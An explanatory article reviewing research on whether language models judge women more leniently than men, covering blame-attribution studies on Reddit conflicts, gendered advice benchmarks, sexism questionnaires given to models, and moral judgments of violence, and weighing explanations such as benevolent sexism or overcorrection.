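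To calculate a sentence's score, the researchers took the share of times people picked it as most biased and subtracted the share of times they picked it as least biased. For example, a sentence that people saw 20 times and picked as most biased 11 times and as least biased once would score 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50. The researchers then converted the scores from a scale of −1 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 1, which turns 0.50 into 0.75.

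To test the scores, Hada and colleagues repeatedly split the judgements at random into two halves and calculated separate scores from each. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.86. This is much more encouraging than the disagreement over backhanded compliments, but the task was easier because the sentences ranged from neutral to blatantly stereotyped, and most people can put those in order. Averages can also correlate highly when individual raters often disagree.

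The scores are also relative to the rest of the collection, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that a sentence is three-quarters sexist, and adding a few hundred crude insults would lower the scores of the sentences already there. The raters looked for *negative* bias, and the researchers found that the scores were most closely related to attacks on people's identity, so a flattering stereotype might get a low score because it sounds kind. To rank compliments, researchers would have to ask raters a different question, such as which sentence most strongly suggests that women are less capable or need protection.

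## Do language models judge women more kindly, and is that benevolent sexism?

Most tests for gender bias in language models look for insults, degrading stereotypes or cases where women are treated worse than men. A model that excuses women more readily than men would pass such tests, because its answers are polite and women seem to benefit. Each answer can also look reasonable until researchers swap the gender and compare the two answers.

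Favouring women in this way resembles the women-are-wonderful effect in people. It could also be benevolent sexism, if the model treats women as people who need protection.

### Who was in the wrong?

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and ask readers whether they were at fault. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) used 11,270 of these posts, each about a conflict between the narrator and one other person. GPT-4o rewrote every post in four versions, one for each combination of man and woman in the two roles. Four models then decided whether the narrator was to blame, and a verdict that both people were at fault counted as blame.

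| Model | Two men | Woman narrator, other a man | Man narrator, other a woman | Two women | Odds ratio, woman as narrator | Odds ratio, woman as other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (32B) | 3% | 2% | 6% | 5% | 0.74 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 13% | 23% | 21% | 0.65 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 7% | 6% | 11% | 10% | 0.48 | 8.1 |
| Qwen (32B) | 20% | 20% | 30% | 29% | 0.91 | 2.7 |

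The percentages are the share of posts in which the model blamed the narrator. Making the narrator a woman cut the odds of blame by 9% to 52%. Making the other person a woman changed the odds more, multiplying them by 2.7 to 9.2.

In one post, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts the degree will justify the extra rent and debt. The partner enrols anyway and then quits. When the partner was a boyfriend, all four models sided with the narrator, and Llama called his decision reasonable. When the partner was a girlfriend, three of the four blamed him, and Llama objected that he had put his own finances ahead of her educational goals. This difference is the effect of the other party's gender. The narrator effect would appear if a model blamed the man but excused a woman who refused to move for the same partner.

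Changing one person's gender altered only 5% (Llama) to 19% (Qwen) of verdicts, and 64% to 73% of those changes favoured women. Some of the changes must be due to chance, since the models occasionally gave different verdicts on identical text, but chance alone would favour men as often as women.

The odds ratios also sound larger than the effect on the whole collection. GPT-5 mini's rate of blame rose from 14% to 23%, which is an odds ratio of only 1.8. The figure of 9.2 is an estimate for a single conflict. It would raise a 10% chance of blame to about 50% but would hardly change a one in 10,000 chance, and the effect on the whole collection is smaller because many of the posts were clear-cut.

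Changing one partner's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one, or the reverse, so Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that weren't about romantic partners. The effect of the other party's gender shrank but remained significant in all four models, with odds ratios of about 2.1 to 4.2. The effect of the narrator's gender remained significant in three.

The narrator effect may look smaller partly because these are first-person stories. In a post about a partner who drops used contact lenses around the house, a single letter shows the narrator's gender ("28m" or "28f"), while "he" or "she" repeatedly shows the partner's. A model could easily give less weight to the narrator's gender.

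Unequal verdicts also don't show which verdict is wrong. Reddit users had blamed the narrator in 44% of the posts where Llama judged the narrator more harshly when the other person was a woman, compared with 17% of the posts where gender never changed its verdict. In many posts in the first group, Llama's mistake may have been to excuse the narrator for wronging a man.

### The same misconduct by a man and a woman

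Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, studied the wording of a model's advice as well as its verdict. Their test, GAMA-Bench, has 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has clearly behaved badly. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner and spends their winter sugar money on something else without the partner's agreement. The researchers wrote each scenario without specifying the narrator's gender, then made two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

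They collected advice from ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and had Gemini 3 Pro score it. These are averages across the ten:

| | Couples: man | Couples: woman | Public conflicts: man | Public conflicts: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts full blame on the narrator | 83% | 60% | 69% | 63% |
| Share of the answer that shows empathy for the narrator | 12% | 21% | 17% | 21% |
| Severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

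In the scenarios about couples, the partner's gender changes along with the narrator's, so a man who wrongs his girlfriend is compared with a woman who wrongs her boyfriend. The 23-point gap in full blame therefore combines the effects of the narrator's gender and the other party's, which Sharma and colleagues separated. In the public scenarios, such as a dispute at work, the other person's gender is unstated, and the gap is only 6 points. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that the other party's gender matters more, although disputes at work also differ from couples' quarrels in other ways.

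A model that scores other models' answers might itself be harsher on men. To check this, Si and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the scorer, and the gaps went in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people also compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing the narrator's gender, and the original scores agreed with the majority 76% to 83% of the time. The scorer's bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

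### Giving a model the sexism questionnaire

A more direct approach is to have a model fill in the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI). In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave it to 17 models, one statement at a time. To see whether the scores predicted behaviour, they also had the models write reference letters for Kelly and Joseph, the invented candidates from Wan and colleagues' study. They then counted the stereotyped words in the letters.

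A model's ASI score did not predict how stereotyped its letters were. If anything, models with lower sexism scores wrote more stereotyped letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the ASI, but its letters were narrowly the most stereotyped, with sentences such as "Her warm and generous spirit makes her a beloved member of our community." Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement like "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not.

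Some models' answers also depended on the order of the answer options. When the researchers reversed it, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer only 19% of the time, close to what random choice among six options would produce. The larger Qwen 2.5 14B gave the same answer 91% of the time.

However, the letters are a poor measure of stereotyping, because the published list of communal words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Since "her" is the counterpart of both "him" and "his", almost any letter about a woman will count as more communal. The researchers also compared the letters with the total ASI score, although the benevolent scale alone would be a more natural predictor of warm words. Their study is good evidence that a low ASI score doesn't guarantee unstereotyped letters, but weaker evidence that the scores are unrelated to anything models do.

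Another difficulty is that models tend to give nice answers to surveys in general. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to answer 406 survey questions as particular real respondents would, then compared their answers with the respondents' own. The models leaned slightly towards the kinder, safer or more socially approved option, averaging 0.527 on a scale where 0.5 means no difference from people. The lean was strongest on questions about avoiding harm (0.569) and those where people want to look good (0.565).

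"Benevolence" in that study means kindness and social approval, not benevolent sexism, and the study did not use the ASI. But the same tendency to give socially approved answers would make ASI scores hard to interpret. A model with this tendency will reject the hostile statements whatever it writes elsewhere. Its answers to the benevolent statements could go either way, because "Women should be cherished and protected by men" sounds kind, but many people today would approve of rejecting it.

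### Protection, suspicion, risk or correction?

Protective paternalism, the belief that men should look after women, is one possible explanation for the harsher verdicts. If it is the cause, models should see a woman as more vulnerable than a man in the same position and judge people more severely for wronging her. To test this, Sharma and colleagues had the models rate the other party on seven qualities from 1 to 10. Making that person a woman raised average ratings of her vulnerability by 0.30 to 0.61 points and of her need for protection by 0.31 to 0.52. It lowered ratings of her control over the situation by 0.15 to 0.22.

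But other ratings were more consistently linked to harsher verdicts. In three of the four models, these were sympathy for her, the harm she had suffered and how reasonable she seemed. A judge can find a woman reasonable without thinking that she needs protection. The models also gave these ratings separately from their verdicts, so the ratings can't show what caused a verdict, and the researchers don't claim to have found a single cause.

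A stereotype of men as aggressors would explain much of the same evidence. It predicts harsher treatment of male narrators, which both studies found. It could also explain why narrators are judged more favorably when the other party is a man, since a model may assume that he provoked them. Models rated the other party 0.34 to 0.55 points less responsible for the conflict when that person was a woman rather than a man, but this gap could reflect either concern for women or suspicion of men. A version with no stated gender would help separate the two explanations. If models judged it like the version with a man, they would be showing special concern for women, and if they judged it like the version with a woman, they would be showing special suspicion of men.

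There is only a little evidence that the models are responding to real differences in risk. Men are stronger on average, and women are more likely to be seriously injured by a partner, so a man's threat may deserve a more urgent response than a woman's. If this explained the gap, it should be largest where someone could get hurt and should disappear in a quarrel about a degree. In GAMA-Bench, the gap in severity was largest for minor violence (0.49 points, against 0.34 to 0.43 for the other conflicts between couples), but the gap in full blame was smallest there (19 points, against 21 to 26). In Sharma and colleagues' data, the effect of the other party's gender was no stronger in posts about safety, and in two models it was stronger in posts about housework.

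The models may also be overcorrecting for past bias against women. Developers who train a model to avoid demeaning women could make it reluctant to criticise them. If so, the gap should grow during the later training that teaches a model how to behave. Si and colleagues tested a small Qwen model before and after such training. In the scenarios about couples, the gap in full blame rose from 7.5 to 25.6 points, but in the public scenarios it rose only from 9.9 to 12.9. Later training therefore seems to widen a gap that already exists. This may happen even if developers aren't trying to correct bias, because the people who rate a model's answers could be passing on their own protectiveness towards women.

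*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) provides better evidence for correction. It tested six models built to make quick decisions for other software. On questions such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, five of the six favoured women over men, by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. The same five favoured non-binary people over men by about as much or more, and almost all the differences by race favoured people who weren't white. A general effort to avoid disadvantaging minorities might explain that pattern, but chivalry towards women wouldn't. However, the effects were small, and the blame studies tested different models.

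### Violence to prevent a catastrophe

*Surprising gender biases in GPT* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 finds it acceptable to hurt one person to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-4 gave harassing a woman the lowest possible rating, 1 out of 7, in all 50 attempts. Its average rating was 3.34 for harassing a man and 3.61 for sacrificing one person of unstated gender. Hardly anyone would think harassing a woman is worse than sacrificing a life, so the model was probably reacting to the subject of harassing women instead of weighing the harm.

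Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, compared how ten newer models judge abuse and torture. A general tendency to protect women should affect judgments of both. Sensitivity to violence against women as a political issue should mainly affect judgments of abuse, because people associate abuse with that issue more than they do torture.

| Average acceptability, from 1 to 7 | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
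|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |

Claude's answers fit the political explanation, while GPT-5.5's fit general protectiveness. Mistral's fit neither well because its difference was significant only for torture. Three of the ten models gave the same answer whoever the victim was. A single explanation for all language models therefore seems unlikely.

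The gap between how models treat men and women also depends on the question. All six models Havinga tested rated violence against a man as more acceptable than violence against a woman when it would prevent a catastrophe, but the gaps for harassment, abuse and torture were small when there was no catastrophe to prevent. In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), which used dilemmas about self-driving cars, older models slightly favored saving men.

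### Does the name fit?

In people, benevolent sexism combines warmth towards women with beliefs that keep them dependent. The blame studies provide good evidence of warmth and some of protectiveness, but hardly any of beliefs about dependence beyond the slightly lower ratings of women's control. The six models that rated women lower for jobs advertised in agentic language come closer to showing such beliefs. To establish benevolent sexism, researchers would need to find both patterns in the same models, and preferably show that the more protective models also rate women lower for these jobs. Until then, "women-are-wonderful effect" is the safer name, because it describes the favourable judgements without assuming a reason for them.

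Whatever its cause, the difference is unfair to men who get harsher verdicts for the same conduct. It may not help women much either. A woman who asks whether she was wrong to read her boyfriend's messages may enjoy a sympathetic answer, but if she was wrong, a franker one would give her a better chance of repairing the relationship.
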